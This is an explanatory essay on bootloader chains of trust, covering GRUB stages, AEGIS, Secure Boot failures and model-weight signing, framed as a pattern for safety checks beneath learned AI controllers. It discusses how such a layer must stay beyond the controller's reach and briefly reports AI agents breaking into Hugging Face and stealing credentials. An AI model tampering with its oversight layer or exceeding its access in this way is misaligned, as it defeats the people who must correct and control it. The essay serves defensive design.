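# Staged bootloaders as a design pattern for safety checks beneath a learned controller

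## What does GRUB's first stage do, and why is it so small?

A boot loader loads an operating system into memory and starts it. Most Linux distributions install one called GRUB, the GRand Unified Bootloader. On older PCs, GRUB runs in stages, and the first stage has only 440 bytes for its code. It starts a much larger second stage, which contains all the complicated code for reading file systems, showing the menu and loading an operating system.

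The arrangement suggests a design for AI systems. A learned controller is a trained model whose outputs steer a machine or a software system, such as a neural network that flies a drone or a language model that issues commands on a server. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. A large model has billions of weights, and engineers cannot read through them the way they can read a short program. They could, though, put a short program underneath the controller, and perhaps that program could load, check or restrain it. But GRUB's first stage does less than this comparison requires, which limits how far GRUB supports the idea.

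### How an older PC starts

When a PC powers on, its processor first runs the BIOS (Basic Input/Output System), software that the manufacturer stores in a memory chip on the motherboard. *BIOS Protection Guidelines* (Cooper, Polk and colleagues, 2011), written for the US standards agency NIST, divides the boot process into five steps. The BIOS may begin with a small core block that can verify the integrity of the other firmware. It then initialises and tests the motherboard, memory and processor. Third, it runs extra firmware for parts like the video card. Fourth, it searches for a boot device and runs the boot loader stored there. Finally, the boot loader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel takes control.

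The fourth step is difficult because a conventional BIOS cannot open a file by name. Disks store data in sectors, traditionally of 512 bytes each, and an operating system uses a file system to organize those sectors into named files. A conventional BIOS has no file-system code, so it instead reads the first sector of the disk, the master boot record (MBR), into memory at a fixed address (0x7c00 in hexadecimal) and jumps to that address. The processor then executes whatever bytes the sector contained.

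### The 512-byte budget

Boot code has to share that sector. IBM introduced the partition table, which records how a disk divides into separate regions, with PC DOS 2.0 in 1983, and put it in the same 512 bytes. Windows NT later added an identifying number just in front of it. The budget now looks like this:

| Bytes | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–439 | 440 | Boot code |
| 440–445 | 6 | Windows disk signature (4 bytes) and padding (2 bytes) |
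| 446–509 | 64 | Partition table, four entries of 16 bytes |
| 510–511 | 2 | End marker |

iPXE's *Mbr.h*, a header file from a program for booting over a network, declares the same structure, although it labels the two padding bytes simply "Unknown". GRUB's older generation, GRUB Legacy, used the same boundaries. Its header file, in the copy that Android's source tree keeps, puts the Windows number at byte 440, the start of the partition table at byte 446 and its end at byte 510.

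Two fields in this layout are called signatures, but neither is cryptographic. The disk signature is an identification number that Windows uses to tell disks apart. The end marker, which programmers also call a "boot signature", is the same two bytes on every bootable disk.

GRUB 2's first stage is a file called boot.img. *GRUB image files*, a chapter of GNU's GRUB manual, gives its size as exactly 512 bytes. Some descriptions say 512 and others 440 because the file is an image of the whole sector, which has 440 bytes for code. The sector has to open with a jump over space reserved for the BIOS parameter block, a small table that certain file systems keep at the start of a partition. A few values that the installer fills in come next. A header file in HelenOS, an experimental operating system, lists the offsets of those values, and the last is at byte 100. That leaves 339 of the 440 bytes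 for the main instructions and the error messages.

GRUB's first stage is small because it has to be compatible with IBM's and Microsoft's use of the same sector, not because its developers wanted a first stage that somebody could verify. They seem to have regarded the limit as a nuisance. A comment in Debian's version of *boot.S*, the assembly-language source of boot.img, reads "Windows NT breaks compatibility by embedding a magic number here." The developers also found a way around the limit. Floppy disks have no partition table, so they put the code for probing a floppy drive in the 64 bytes where a hard disk would have one, and the comment beside it reads "Kinda sneaky, huh?" Developers who wanted a minimal first stage for an auditor's sake would be unlikely to have looked for space for more code.

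### What boot.img does, step by step

The source follows a single path from the first instruction to the last, with some detours for old or faulty hardware.

1. The code jumps over the parameter block and switches off interrupts, the signals by which devices break into a running program. It corrects the number of the boot drive if the BIOS has supplied an implausible one. It then sets up a stack, an area of memory for temporary values, and switches interrupts back on.
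2. It looks at a byte that can name a particular disk. The value 0xff means "use the drive the machine booted from". It saves the drive number on the stack and prints "GRUB " on the screen.
3. It fetches a stored sector number, eight bytes long, from byte 92 of its own sector. This number gives the position on the disk of the first sector of core.img, the next piece of GRUB.
4. It calls the BIOS's disk service to read that one sector. If the BIOS lacks the modern form of the service, the code converts the number into a cylinder, head and sector, the coordinates of older disks, and calls the older form.
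5. It copies the 512 bytes from the temporary buffer to the address where core.img expects to run, 0x8000.
6. It jumps to that address.

The sector number in step 3 keeps the code small enough to fit. Finding core.img by name would require a file-system driver, which would not fit in 339 bytes, so the installer works out the location beforehand and writes that sector number into boot.img.

Several of these steps include tests, all of which concern reading the disk. The code checks whether the drive number is plausible, whether the sector number fits the disk's geometry, and whether the BIOS reported an error. If it can't read the sector, it prints a message such as "Read Error" or "Geom Error" and stops in an endless loop. It never checks the contents of the 512 bytes it reads, so if an attacker has replaced GRUB's program in that sector, boot.img copies and starts the attacker's program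 in the same way.

### From one sector to a menu

The sector that boot.img loads is a tiny program called diskboot.img. Its one advantage over boot.img is that it can read more than one sector. In Debian's *diskboot.S*, the sector ends with a block list. Each 12-byte entry gives a starting sector, a count of sectors and a place in memory. The code reads the listed sectors in batches of at most 127, printing a dot after each batch. When it reaches an entry with a count of zero, it jumps to the code it has loaded. It doesn't check the content of what it loads either.

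That code is the rest of core.img. It contains GRUB's basic device and file handling, a simple command line for emergencies, and a selection of modules, each built separately to add one ability. These usually include whatever GRUB needs to read the directory /boot/grub. This makes core.img the first piece in the sequence that can open a file by name, so an administrator can move or replace files in that directory without anyone recomputing sector numbers.

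Space also limits core.img, which normally sits in the gap between the master boot record and the first partition. Many partitioning tools used to make this gap only 31 KiB long, and GNU gives areas "as small as 32KB" as the reason for the modular design. In the manual's *BIOS installation* chapter, GNU now recommends a gap of at least 1000 KiB, because 31 KiB is too little for code that can reliably parse complicated file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS.

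Everything else, such as the menu, additional file systems and the routines that start Linux or another operating system, comes from modules that core.img loads from the disk. The two-stage terminology comes from GRUB Legacy. The GRUB Legacy edition of GNU's *GRUB image files* describes a single large file, stage2, which "does everything but booting up itself", and an optional "Stage 1.5" as a bridge to it. GRUB 2 has no stage2 file, and its second stage consists of core.img and the modules.

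The gap after the boot record is not reserved for any one program, and some proprietary software hides licensing data there. GRUB's installer therefore avoids sectors that it finds in use by other software. It can also add a Reed–Solomon code to core.img, which is redundant data that GRUB uses to rebuild damaged bytes at start-up. This helps against accidental damage but not against an attacker, who can replace core.img and compute matching redundant data for the replacement. The repair code itself has to lie outside the protected region because it must run before anything has been repaired.

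### What changes on UEFI machines

Newer PCs use UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) firmware instead of the conventional BIOS. UEFI firmware can read file systems, so it starts a boot loader from a file on a designated system partition. The UEFI Forum's *Overview* points out that this requires no change to the first sector. On these machines GRUB starts from an ordinary file, typically grubx64.efi, which replaces boot.img, diskboot.img and core.img, so the 440-byte program is not used.

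GRUB's developers dropped the tiny first stage on machines that did not require it, which is fairly good evidence that they did not value it as a checkpoint. On these machines, the firmware runs before GRUB. It is vastly larger than 440 bytes, and PC makers put the mechanism for checking a boot loader's signature there.

### Small, fixed, verifiable?

Anyone who wants to copy GRUB's first stage for AI safety probably wants a layer that is small, fixed and verifiable. GRUB's first stage fits some of these descriptions better than others.

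The source file for GRUB's first stage, boot.img, is 553 lines long, including the licence and comments, and a competent assembly programmer could read it in an afternoon. It stays small by relying on the BIOS to carry out every disk read and print every character, so an auditor who reads all of boot.img has still not read the code that fetches core.img from the disk. Cooper and colleagues note that the BIOS typically sits in flash memory that end users can modify. BIOSes also contain mistakes, and the source of boot.img works around at least three different ones, including one that its comments attribute to a particular version from the manufacturer AST.

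"Fixed" is harder to defend. boot.img starts out as the same file everywhere, but the installer alters it before writing it to the disk. Debian's *setup.c*, from version 2.14 of GRUB, contains the procedure:

- The installer reads boot.img and refuses to go on unless it is exactly 512 bytes long.
- It reads the sector already on the disk and copies the old parameter block, disk signature and partition table into the new image.
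- On a hard disk it replaces two bytes of code with instructions that do nothing, which activates the correction for faulty drive numbers.
- It writes in the location of core.img.
- It writes core.img to the disk, and then the finished boot sector.

The first sector therefore differs from one machine to the next, which is a modest inconvenience because an inspector could ignore the fields that are supposed to vary. A more serious problem is that the installer runs inside the operating system, where any other program with administrator rights can write to the same sector. An intruder who takes over the running system can replace the first stage, boot.img, and keep control after a restart, even though boot.img runs before the operating system. A safety layer beneath a learned controller would have the same weakness if the controller, or any software it can command, could modify the layer's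 code.

The word "verifiable" covers two properties. People can verify boot.img, within the limits just described, but boot.img itself verifies nothing and lacks everything it would need to do so.

The simplest check would use a hash, which is a short number computed from a file of any length. In practice, the hash changes if any bit of the file changes. A boot stage could store the next stage's hash, recompute it at each start, and refuse to jump if the two numbers differed. The drawback is that every legitimate update to the next stage requires a new stored hash.

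A digital signature avoids this. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The boot stage then needs to store only the public key, and the developers sign each new version as they release it. Cooper and colleagues recommend signing updates to the BIOS itself, so that the machine rejects any update image that is not authentic. Both methods work only if an attacker cannot change the stored hash or public key. An ordinary boot sector cannot protect them, because a program that can overwrite core.img can also overwrite the boot sector.

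boot.img also has no role once it has jumped. Programs often run other code by means of a call, which records where to return to when the other code finishes. boot.img uses a plain jump, and nothing ever returns to it. diskboot.img goes on using the stack that boot.img set up and a few values that it left in the processor's registers, and that is all that remains in use. By the time Linux is running, boot.img has no means of observing the system, let alone of stopping it.

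### Three jobs for a small layer

The idea of a small trusted program beneath a large one conflates three jobs that a design for AI needs to keep separate.

**Handing over control** means loading a component into memory and starting it. For a learned controller, a program does this by reading the weights from storage and starting the model. Such a program has to be written anyway, but making it very small does not by itself make it safer, just as boot.img's small size does not stop it from starting the wrong code.

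A **load-time check** runs once, before a component starts. The small layer compares a hash or verifies a signature, and stops if the result is wrong. This can catch a corrupted or swapped file. Applied to a learned controller, the check can establish that the weights are the ones some person or company approved, but not how they will behave in a situation that nobody tried beforehand.

A **run-time guard** is a layer that stays active and can block or replace a learned controller's actions. A guard on a drone might override any steering command that would take the aircraft into a forbidden zone. It must sit between the controller and the motors for the whole flight, and it needs a specification, a precise statement of what the drone must not do. GRUB's first stage has no equivalent of this continuous position or of the specification.

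Each job can be done without the others. GRUB on an old PC hands over control without any check. A run-time guard can supervise a learned controller whose weights nobody verified, and a correctly signed model can run without a guard. So evidence that small programs do one of these jobs well is weak evidence that they can do another.

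## How does a boot stage check the next one, and how has that failed?

Neither boot.img nor the other boot code on a typical PC of the 1990s checked the hash or signature of the next stage before jumping to it. *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture* (Arbaugh, Farber and Smith, 1997) described how to add such checks to an ordinary IBM-compatible PC. Its design, AEGIS, builds a chain of trust, in which each component checks the next before starting it.

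Arbaugh and colleagues argued that nobody can trust an operating system started by an untrusted program, however secure the system's own code is. Designers of secure systems usually got around this by counting all the boot code as part of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. Arbaugh and colleagues thought this gave users "a false sense of security". Trusting all the boot code was also unnecessary, because a much smaller piece of code could check the rest.

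### AEGIS

The design rests on three assumptions:

1. The attacker cannot or will not replace the motherboard, the processor or one protected part of the BIOS.
2. A certificate authority exists, which is an organization that vouches for who owns which public key.
3. The machine has a trusted source of good copies for repairs, either on a memory card inside it or on another computer that it can reach over a secure connection.

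The first assumption was already somewhat doubtful. Arbaugh, Keromytis and colleagues (1997) noted in *Automated Recovery in a Secure Bootstrap Process* that Intel had just disclosed a way to update the microcode (the lowest layer of instructions) in its newer processors during start-up. They proposed that AEGIS check the microcode too.

AEGIS divides the machine into six levels:

| Level | Contents | Checked by |
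|---|---|---|
| 0 | A small part of the BIOS, with signatures, public keys and recovery code | Nothing |
| 1 | The rest of the BIOS and its settings | Level 0 |
| 2 | Firmware on expansion cards, such as video cards | Level 1 |
| 3 | The boot sector and any further boot loader | Level 1 |
| 4 | The operating system | Level 3 |
| 5 | User programs and other machines on the network | Level 4, optionally |

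Level 0 is the root of trust, the component at the bottom of the chain, which nothing else checks. When the power comes on, it computes a simple checksum of its own code. Like the redundant data in core.img, this catches accidental damage but not deliberate tampering. Level 0 then hashes the rest of the BIOS and compares the result with a stored signature. If they match, it passes control to the rest of the BIOS, which checks the firmware on each expansion card in the same way before running it, and then checks the boot sector. If the boot loader has two stages, the first verifies the second. The last stage verifies the kernel.

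AEGIS keeps the verification code in the BIOS, so the boot sector hardly has to grow, which makes the 440-byte limit less of a problem.

A machine that finds an altered component can issue a warning and carry on, but this risks running malicious code. If it refuses to run the component, an attacker can disable the machine by corrupting a single file. Arbaugh and colleagues rejected both responses for important machines such as network switches, and had AEGIS replace the bad component with a good copy. For part of the BIOS, the machine copies a replacement from the memory card. For anything later in the sequence, it starts a small recovery system from the card, fetches a signed copy from the trusted computer, installs it and restarts, all without a user's help. If the trusted computer does not answer after several attempts, the machine halts or continues in some limited way, depending on the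 owner's policy.

### The recurrence, and one altered component

Arbaugh and colleagues wrote the chain as a recurrence, a rule that computes each value from the one before it:

I(0) = true

I(i+1) = I(i) AND V(i)(L(i+1))

Here I(i) is true if level i is intact, and L(i+1) is the code of the next level up. Level i runs the verification function V(i), which hashes that code and returns true if the hash matches the signed one. A level therefore counts as intact only if it passed its check and every level below it is intact.

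A real PC departs slightly from this rule. Expansion cards return control to the BIOS when they finish, so level 2 never starts level 3. Level 1 has to check both, and it checks every card separately:

I(2) = I(1) AND V(1)(card 1) AND … AND V(1)(card n)

I(3) = I(2) AND V(1)(L(3))

Suppose that an intruder has overwritten the boot sector, which belongs to level 3, and has left everything else alone. The values come out as follows:

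- I(0) = true, by assumption.
- I(1) = true AND true = true, because the BIOS matches its signature.
- I(2) = true AND true = true, because the cards match theirs.
- I(3) = true AND false = false, because the boot sector's hash has changed.
- I(4) = false AND V(3)(L(4)) = false.

The last value is false whatever V(3) returns. This matters because V(3) now runs inside the intruder's boot sector, and the intruder could have made it return true for any kernel. In practice the machine doesn't run V(3), because it starts the recovery process as soon as the check on level 3 fails.

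If the intruder alters level 0 instead, the recurrence gives no protection, because every later check depends on that level. I(0) is still true because the designers set it to true rather than computing it. The altered V(0) can return true for an altered BIOS, whose V(1) can return true for an altered boot sector, and so on up to the kernel. Every value is then true, even though the intruder controls the whole machine.

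### What the checks cost

The AEGIS prototype was unfinished when the 1997 paper appeared, partly because the team had trouble obtaining source code for a BIOS. So Arbaugh and colleagues estimated the extra start-up time from published benchmarks for a 90 MHz Pentium, assuming the hash function MD5 and a 1024-bit signing key. For the boot loader and kernel sizes, they used those of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system.

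| What the machine verifies | Size | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the BIOS | 128 KB | 0.0185 s |
| Three expansion cards | 96 KB | 0.0160 s |
| Two boot loader stages | about 7 KB | 0.018 s |
| Kernel | 1,352 KB | 0.114 s |
| Total | | 0.1665 s |

These numbers fit a hashing speed of about 13 MB per second plus 0.0085 seconds for each signature. If so, the estimate counts only one signature for the three cards. Counting all three would raise the total to about 0.18 seconds, which is still negligible compared with the time a PC of that period took to start.

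MD5 has proved to be a poor choice. Researchers have since found practical ways to construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker could submit a harmless program for signing and later substitute a harmful one with the same hash. The follow-up paper had already switched to a newer function, SHA-1, but in 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A machine with either function built into an unalterable level 0 could not switch to a safer one.

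### Phones and PCs today

Apple's phones follow the AEGIS pattern closely. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor first runs the Boot ROM, read-only code built into the chip during manufacturing. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on the bootloader, iBoot, which then checks the kernel. Phones with older processors have one more loader between the Boot ROM and iBoot. If a check fails, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings, whereas an AEGIS machine would repair itself.

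PCs use UEFI Secure Boot, which has to accommodate many manufacturers and operating systems. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of keys. The Platform Key, which usually belongs to the hardware maker, is at the top. Key Exchange Keys are below it, and their holders may change two lists in the firmware. One list contains the keys and hashes that the firmware accepts, and the other, often called dbx, contains those it must reject. The firmware checks both lists before it starts a boot program.

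Most PCs accept programs that Microsoft has signed. Linux distributors release new boot loaders often and would not want to ask Microsoft to sign each one, so they use a small program called shim. Microsoft signs shim, which contains the distributor's own certificate. The firmware checks shim, shim checks GRUB, and GRUB checks the kernel. The machine's owner can also register additional keys with shim. Shim is a better model than boot.img for a small safety layer because its main purpose is to check the larger program that follows.

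In measured boot, each stage hashes the next and sends the hash to a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, before handing over control. The chip hashes the new value together with the one already in one of its registers and stores the result there. The final value depends on every component and their order, and software can't directly set the register to a value of its choice. Measured boot doesn't block anything, so an altered kernel still starts. But the chip can then produce an attestation, a signed report of the software the machine has loaded, and another computer can refuse to deal with the machine based on that report.

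The record can also affect the machine itself. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, has the chip release the disk's key only if a particular register holds the expected value. Otherwise the user must enter a recovery key. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) reports that a batch of HP firmware updates in April 2026 could disrupt these measurements, after which some laptops required the recovery key at every restart. BitLocker responds the same way whether an attack or a faulty update changed the hash.

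### What a passed check establishes

A passed signature check shows only that a key holder approved the bytes, whether they are a boot program or a model's weights. The key holder may not have examined them carefully. Arbaugh and colleagues warned that signing a "buggy" or malicious component could itself cause a breach, and they intended to look for flaws before signing anything.

There have since been many examples in the PC industry. In June 2026, the CERT Coordination Center, which collects reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, listed a dozen boot-time programs that computer makers had signed with their own keys. CERT Coordination Center's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) explains that most of them were command-line tools for diagnostics and repair. Some could change any part of memory, which helps technicians but also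 lets an attacker run unapproved code. The programs were genuine and intact, and most of their powers had been built in on purpose. The makers had to add their own tools to the list of forbidden programs.

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, reported a similar case in October 2025. More than 200,000 Framework laptops and desktops had shipped with signed diagnostic tools that could switch off signature checking. With checking off, Windows still showed Secure Boot as enabled. That status reflects a setting, so it is poor evidence that the checks are still running.

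### BootHole

The best-known failure of a chain of trust was BootHole, a flaw in GRUB that Eclypsium researchers Mickey Shkatov and Jesse Michael reported to its developers in April 2020. When GRUB starts, it reads a text file of settings, grub.cfg, that specifies what to show in the menu and what to load. CERT Coordination Center's *GRUB2 bootloader is vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2020) explains that certain contents of this file made GRUB write past the end of the memory set aside for them. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore write a grub.cfg that made GRUB run the attacker's code before the operating system loaded.

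Every signature check passed during such an attack. The firmware verified shim and shim verified GRUB, and neither program had changed. The settings file was unsigned, and signing it would have been awkward because its contents differ between machines and owners edit them.

In the recurrence, V hashes only L. The check doesn't cover anything a verified program reads afterwards, so the program has to handle hostile input safely by itself. GRUB's second stage is large and parses many kinds of file, which gives it many opportunities to fail. A learned controller is even more exposed, because nearly everything it acts on, from camera images to messages, arrives after any load-time check and carries no signature.

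Repairing GRUB did not end the problem, because old copies still carried valid signatures and an attacker could install one on an updated machine. GRUB's maintainers explained in Linux Today's *An inside look at CVE-2020-10713, a.k.a. the GRUB2 “BootHole”* that the fix required changes to GRUB, shim, the Linux kernel, a tool that installs firmware updates and the signing process. Vendors then had to revoke the older programs by adding their hashes, or the keys that signed them, to the forbidden list on every affected machine.

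The Linux distributor Ubuntu had signed all of its vulnerable copies of GRUB with a 2012 key, so it planned to revoke that key and signed the repaired versions with a newer one. Ubuntu's *BootHole* (2020) warns owners who keep several operating systems on one computer to update all of them before the revocation. The systems share a revocation list stored on the motherboard, so a revocation installed by one can stop another from starting.

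Ubuntu released its repaired GRUB on July 29, 2020, almost four months after it learned of the flaw. Some machines then failed to start. Two days after the release, Ubuntu issued corrected packages for three releases and withdrew the update for a fourth. Many of the affected machines did not use Secure Boot, so their owners took on the risk of the update though they had never had Secure Boot's protection.

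### Old programs with good signatures

Attackers have since repeatedly brought back old signed programs. BlackLotus, malware that loads before Windows, replaced the current Windows boot manager with an older, flawed version that Microsoft had also signed. Eclypsium notes that Microsoft patched the underlying flaw in May 2023, but the patch did not revoke the old boot managers. Administrators had to trigger the revocation themselves.

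ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identifies 11 old, vulnerable copies of shim that Microsoft had signed and nobody had revoked. CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) traces them to several Linux distributions, a disk-wiping tool, PC diagnostics and an exam system from Finland's Matriculation Examination Board. Shim's developers had fixed the flaws years earlier, but many of these vendors had made their own copies and did not update them.

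Even people who had never installed the old software were at risk, because an attacker could carry one of these shims to any PC that accepted Microsoft's 2011 certificate for third-party programs, whatever operating system it ran. A PC that accepts a key accepts everything the key's holder has ever signed, including programs the holder has forgotten. The firmware maker AMI told CERT that its products did not contain the faulty shims, but that machines built on those products would still load one. ESET, a security company, reported the shims on February 16, 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on June 9, after postponing the date once.

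Listing each bad program separately becomes unwieldy, so shim's developers introduced a way to revoke programs by version number, called SBAT. Each boot program carries a generation number, and the machine stores the lowest generation it will accept. Developers raise a program's number when they fix a serious flaw, and a single change to the stored minimum then blocks every older copy that has a number. Most of the shims that ESET found were too old to have a generation number.

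GRUB has continued to need such revocations. Five years after BootHole, new flaws were still turning up in its second stage, as one might expect from a large program that reads complicated input. A record from GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, describes a flaw published in February 2025 that might let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. The flaw was in a GRUB command that checks signatures, so code added for security had created an opening. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in GNU GRUB* (2025) lists six more from November, at least one of which lets someone with physical access crash the machine but not take it over. The update from openSUSE (2025), another Linux distributor, fixed several of these and raised GRUB's generation number to 6.

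### When the certificates expired

Secure Boot's keys have a limited life as well. Microsoft issued its original certificates in 2011, and Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) gives the usual reason for replacing them, which is that old credentials can become a weak point as cryptography advances. Three of them reached their expiry dates in 2026. Notebookcheck gives these dates, though Eclypsium puts the first one three days later:

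| 2011 certificate | What it authorizes | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Microsoft's changes to the accepted and forbidden lists | June 24, 2026 |
| Microsoft Corporation UEFI CA | Shim, other non-Windows boot programs and card firmware | June 27, 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | Windows's own boot manager | October 19, 2026 |

In February, Microsoft said in *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) that a machine without the 2023 replacements for its 2011 certificates would still start normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, but would get no new protections for the boot process, including revocations. By October 24, all the 2011 certificates had expired, and Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, described machines in the condition Microsoft had described.

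In the follow-up AEGIS paper, an out-of-date certificate counts as a failed check, just like an altered file, and the machine must try to obtain a valid replacement before it runs the component. A PC with Secure Boot instead keeps working and gradually becomes less safe. That is probably the better choice for home computers, since a mass failure to start would have done more immediate harm than the attacks, but it leaves the owner with no obvious sign that anything is wrong. Eclypsium warns that such a machine's forbidden list may never be updated after the certificate expires, so attackers can keep using every flaw found later. Eclypsium sells software for finding these machines, so it has an interest in raising the alarm, but Microsoft's account of the mechanism matches its own.

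The new certificates were difficult to install on some machines. Microsoft sent them out in stages with its monthly updates, and on July 15 it held an online session where administrators could question its engineers and PC makers. Windows Latest collected the problems that went unsolved. An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops found in testing that forcing the update sent machines into BitLocker's recovery screen. Another had about 700 machines that accepted one certificate but not a second. Some older HP models had too little firmware memory to hold the new certificates. Earlier in the year, a writer for the site had given up trying to update one desktop and replaced its motherboard.

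People come to a help session because something has gone wrong, so these cases don't indicate how often the update failed. They do show that a repair mechanism also needs maintenance. It depends on a valid key, spare memory and firmware that handles an update correctly, and on many PCs nobody had put that part of the firmware to real use since the PC left the factory.

### A fixed stage or a repairable one

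A maker could avoid all this by fixing the first stage permanently, as Apple does with its Boot ROM. An intruder can't rewrite it, even with full control of the running phone, but neither can Apple. In 2019 a security researcher published checkm8, a method of attacking the Boot ROM in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could correct the flaw only in chips it had not yet made, so the phones already sold will always have it.

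The damage was limited because an attacker has to connect the phone to a computer by cable and repeat the attack after each restart, since neither the attacker nor Apple can change the read-only code. The flaw was in the code that lets a phone accept repairs over USB, not in the signature check. AEGIS also puts recovery code in level 0. Any feature that a designer adds to the fixed stage, even one meant for safety, adds code that nobody can correct later.

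Vendors could respond to BootHole and the forgotten shims because a PC's lists of allowed and blocked boot software can be updated. But attackers can try to change those lists too, and faulty updates have left working machines unable to start.

Most designs therefore combine the two. A small fixed stage contains a public key and enough code to check one signature, and the next stage is replaceable. If the maker finds a flaw in the replaceable stage, it signs a new version. The fixed stage then needs a record of which old versions to reject. That record changes over time, so it has to be kept in writable memory. A first stage that was fixed in every respect could never revoke a signature. A safety layer beneath a learned controller also needs some part that can be changed, so that somebody can withdraw approval from a controller that turns out to be dangerous. The design must keep the controller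 from gaining that ability or blocking its use.

### Who holds the keys

Apple holds the signing key for iPhones, which start only operating systems that Apple has approved. On a PC, several parties can hold keys. The hardware maker usually owns the Platform Key, Microsoft and the maker may both hold Key Exchange Keys, and any holder of a Key Exchange Key can change the lists of allowed and forbidden boot software. A Linux user can also add a key through shim without asking either company. Adding key holders makes the machine useful to more people, but carelessness by any one of them can undo the protection.

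The owner of a machine does not always hold a signing key. AEGIS would reject a new expansion card or a different operating system until somebody had installed a signature for it. Arbaugh and colleagues presented this as a benefit because it lets an administrator control a machine's configuration. An owner who is not the administrator might well object to needing someone else's approval to install something.

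Whoever holds a key must also keep it secret, and the industry has sometimes failed to do so. In 2024, the security company Binarly disclosed a problem it named PKfail. According to Eclypsium's summary, it affected more than 813 device models from makers including Dell, Acer, Lenovo and HP. These machines shipped with a Platform Key that AMI had created for testing and marked "DO NOT TRUST", and the secret half of one such key later leaked on GitHub. Anyone who has it can approve new keys at every level below, then sign malicious boot code that passes every check.

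## Can a small loader check a model's weights before running them?

A large model's weights reach a server as files, so a loader can check them the way AEGIS checked a kernel. It can hash the files, compare the result with a hash that a key holder has signed, and start the model only if the two match. The main practical difference is size. AEGIS's example kernel was 1.35 MB, while Kimi K2, a language model that anyone can download, takes up 554 GB, about 400,000 times as much.

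In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which gave publishers a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for models of any size and file type.

### Signing a model, step by step

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. Besides the weights, these include configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model reads.
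2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's secret key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's program checks the signature on the manifest.
6. It then hashes each file again and compares the results with the manifest.

*model-signing 1.1.1*, the documentation for the standard tool, puts the signature check before the hash check. This order is sensible because, until the signature has passed, an attacker could have written the hashes in the manifest.

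An attacker who changes a weights file must also update the manifest to match, which invalidates the signature. In OMS, a single signature covers the whole list of files. This also guards against combining the weights from one genuine release with the configuration from another, which might work if the publisher had signed every file separately.

A publisher can sign a model with an ordinary key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, and the service records the signature in a public log. Google recommends this as the default because most developers prefer not to manage keys. It also reduces the risk of another PKfail, since the publisher has no long-lived key that could leak. Someone who takes over the publisher's account can still sign a bad model, but the signature will appear in the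 log.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalog, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, and then run the checking tool. Because the certificate comes from the same service as the model, a user who downloads all three each time is poorly protected against an attacker who controls that service. Keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier date would be safer.

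Google has tried OMS on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which the site signs each model during upload, using the uploader's identity. This requires almost no work from the publisher, but it can't reveal tampering that happened before the upload.

An iPhone's Boot ROM will not start an unsigned loader, even if the owner wants it to. The OMS tool only reports whether verification succeeded, and an operator can ignore the result or never run the tool. An equivalent of verified boot requires building the check into the program that loads the model and preventing others from replacing that program.

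In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, and stole credentials for several of its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered any public model. If a model's publisher had signed it, users could check the signature to confirm that their own copy was unaltered. Everyone else had to rely on the company's investigation.

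### Weights that can run code

Some model files can take over a computer before the model produces any output. Many older models use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and one of these instructions calls a named function with stored arguments. Usually the function creates an array of numbers. An attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs a system command, and Python will call it while loading the file.

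Safetensors, a newer format, leaves out the instructions. The file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions, and start and end positions, and the rest of the file is plain numbers. A loader can check the listed positions with arithmetic. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the header is wrong if the matrix's start and end positions are any other distance apart.

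The two formats need different checks. For safetensors, a short parser can establish that loading the file will only copy numbers into memory, whoever made the file. For pickle, the loader must either check the signature before opening the file, and still rely on the signer's honesty and care, or restrict which functions the file may call. PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, made a restricted mode the default in version 2.6. Its developers later disclosed that in earlier versions a crafted file could run code even in that mode.

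A model whose weights are stored in safetensors can still be unsafe to load. Google notes that models sometimes come with arbitrary code alongside the weights, and a loader that runs this code takes the same risk as one that loads a pickle file. Even when loading is safe, the network can still do harm when it runs.

### How long does hashing take?

Hashing 554 GB could be slow enough that operators skip it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) argue in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that this often happens, and propose moving the hashing from the main processor (CPU) to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model.

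One estimate is that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each with SHA-256, a widely used hash function. That is 500,000 GB at 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. The same source estimates "several minutes" for a single 100 GB model, which implies a lower speed, so these figures are only reliable to an order of magnitude.

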